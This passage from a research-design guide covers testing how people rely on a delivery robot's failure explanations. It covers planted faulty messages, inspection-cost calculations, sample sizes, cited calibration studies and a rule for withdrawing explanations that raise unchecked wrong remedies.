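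In the group that reads the new draft, two of the eight failure messages should be deliberately wrong or incomplete. One might report a lock when a box is blocking the door, and the other might mention only one of two causes. The failures that get faulty messages should vary from person to person, so that an easy failure doesn't distort the result. Some errors should contradict the recording, and others should be impossible to spot. The researchers should warn people that some messages may be wrong, without saying which, and explain the errors afterwards.

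Robb and colleagues used successful runs only for practice. Scoring them would show whether a message leads people to see faults that aren't there. In one successful run, the robot could wait for someone to come through the door and then continue. To test whether trust follows reliability, they would also need groups that see different numbers of successes.

The choice of remedy could use real money, as Violette and colleagues did with their bets. Suppose each person starts with $10, a wrong decision costs 80 cents and an inspection costs 20 cents. If *p* is the chance that the person's diagnosis is right, the expected cost of acting without an inspection is:

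expected cost = (1 − p) × 80 cents

A 20-cent inspection is worth buying when skipping it would lose more than 20 cents on average, which happens when *p*, the chance of being right, is below 75%. Someone who feels 80% sure will skip it. If people who feel that sure are right only 45% of the time, skipping the inspection saves them 20 cents but loses them 44 cents on average.

Comparing people's answers before and after an explanation can make the explanation seem responsible for an improvement that had another cause. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered alone, again after seeing an AI's prediction, and again after seeing its explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% at the start to 48.8% at the end, and confidence also rose, but the explanation did not detectably improve accuracy beyond the prediction alone (p = 0.960). In the door test,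 the action-only group guards against the same mistake by showing how much people gain from learning only which action failed.

The researchers should also report confidence separately for right and wrong answers. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people tried to identify the goals of reinforcement learning agents from different types of explanation. More confident people were more accurate with one type but less accurate with another.

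Asking people to predict the robot's deliveries is a better test than asking whether the robot seems predictable. In *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), adding noise to a system that judged the sentiment of sentences made people worse at predicting its output but did not change how predictable they thought it was.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who already knew how to solve a problem judged an AI's answer most accurately without an explanation, while those who couldn't solve it did better with one. Results for people who diagnosed the door correctly at the start should therefore be reported separately.

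The groups would have to be much larger than in most of the robot studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct diagnoses from 60% to 70%, researchers need about 350 people per group if each person gives one answer. Collecting several answers from each person reduces that number, but less than proportionally, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

### When to withdraw an explanation people like

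Designers should withdraw an explanation, even one people like, if it leads more of them to choose a wrong remedy without checking than the action-only message does. This can happen even if their diagnoses are no worse. Suppose people misdiagnose half of all failures with either message. If they inspect the door in 60% of those cases after the action-only message, they choose a wrong remedy without checking in 20% of all failures. If a more reassuring message lowers the inspection rate to 30%, that figure rises to 35%.

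In the inspection study, history-only messages raised confidence without improving diagnoses, which is a reason to consider withdrawing an explanation before accuracy falls. Higher confidence alone doesn't justify withdrawal, because it can also improve calibration. If a test doesn't include a choice with consequences, the closest warning sign is higher confidence in wrong diagnoses with no gain in accuracy.

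The decision also depends on how often the robot's explanations will be wrong in use. These invented results show how to take that into account:

| | Action-only message | Draft with the correct cause | Draft with a wrong cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong remedy without an inspection | 20% | 4% | 70% |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 5.7 |

The overall rate for the draft is:

wrong remedies = share of correct messages × 4% + share of wrong messages × 70%

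If the robot names the correct cause 90% of the time, the rate is 10.6%, and the draft is better than the action-only message. If it is right only 70% of the time, the rate is 23.8%, and the designer should withdraw the draft. The two messages perform equally well when the robot is right about 76% of the time. The satisfaction scores would not reveal the problem because they are nearly the same for both versions of the draft.

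Designers should set the rule before they see the results. They also have to decide how to weigh different mistakes, since calling maintenance unnecessarily is much less serious than forcing a door that someone is standing behind. After withdrawing a draft, they can use the version written for unknown causes, which still includes steps people can try.
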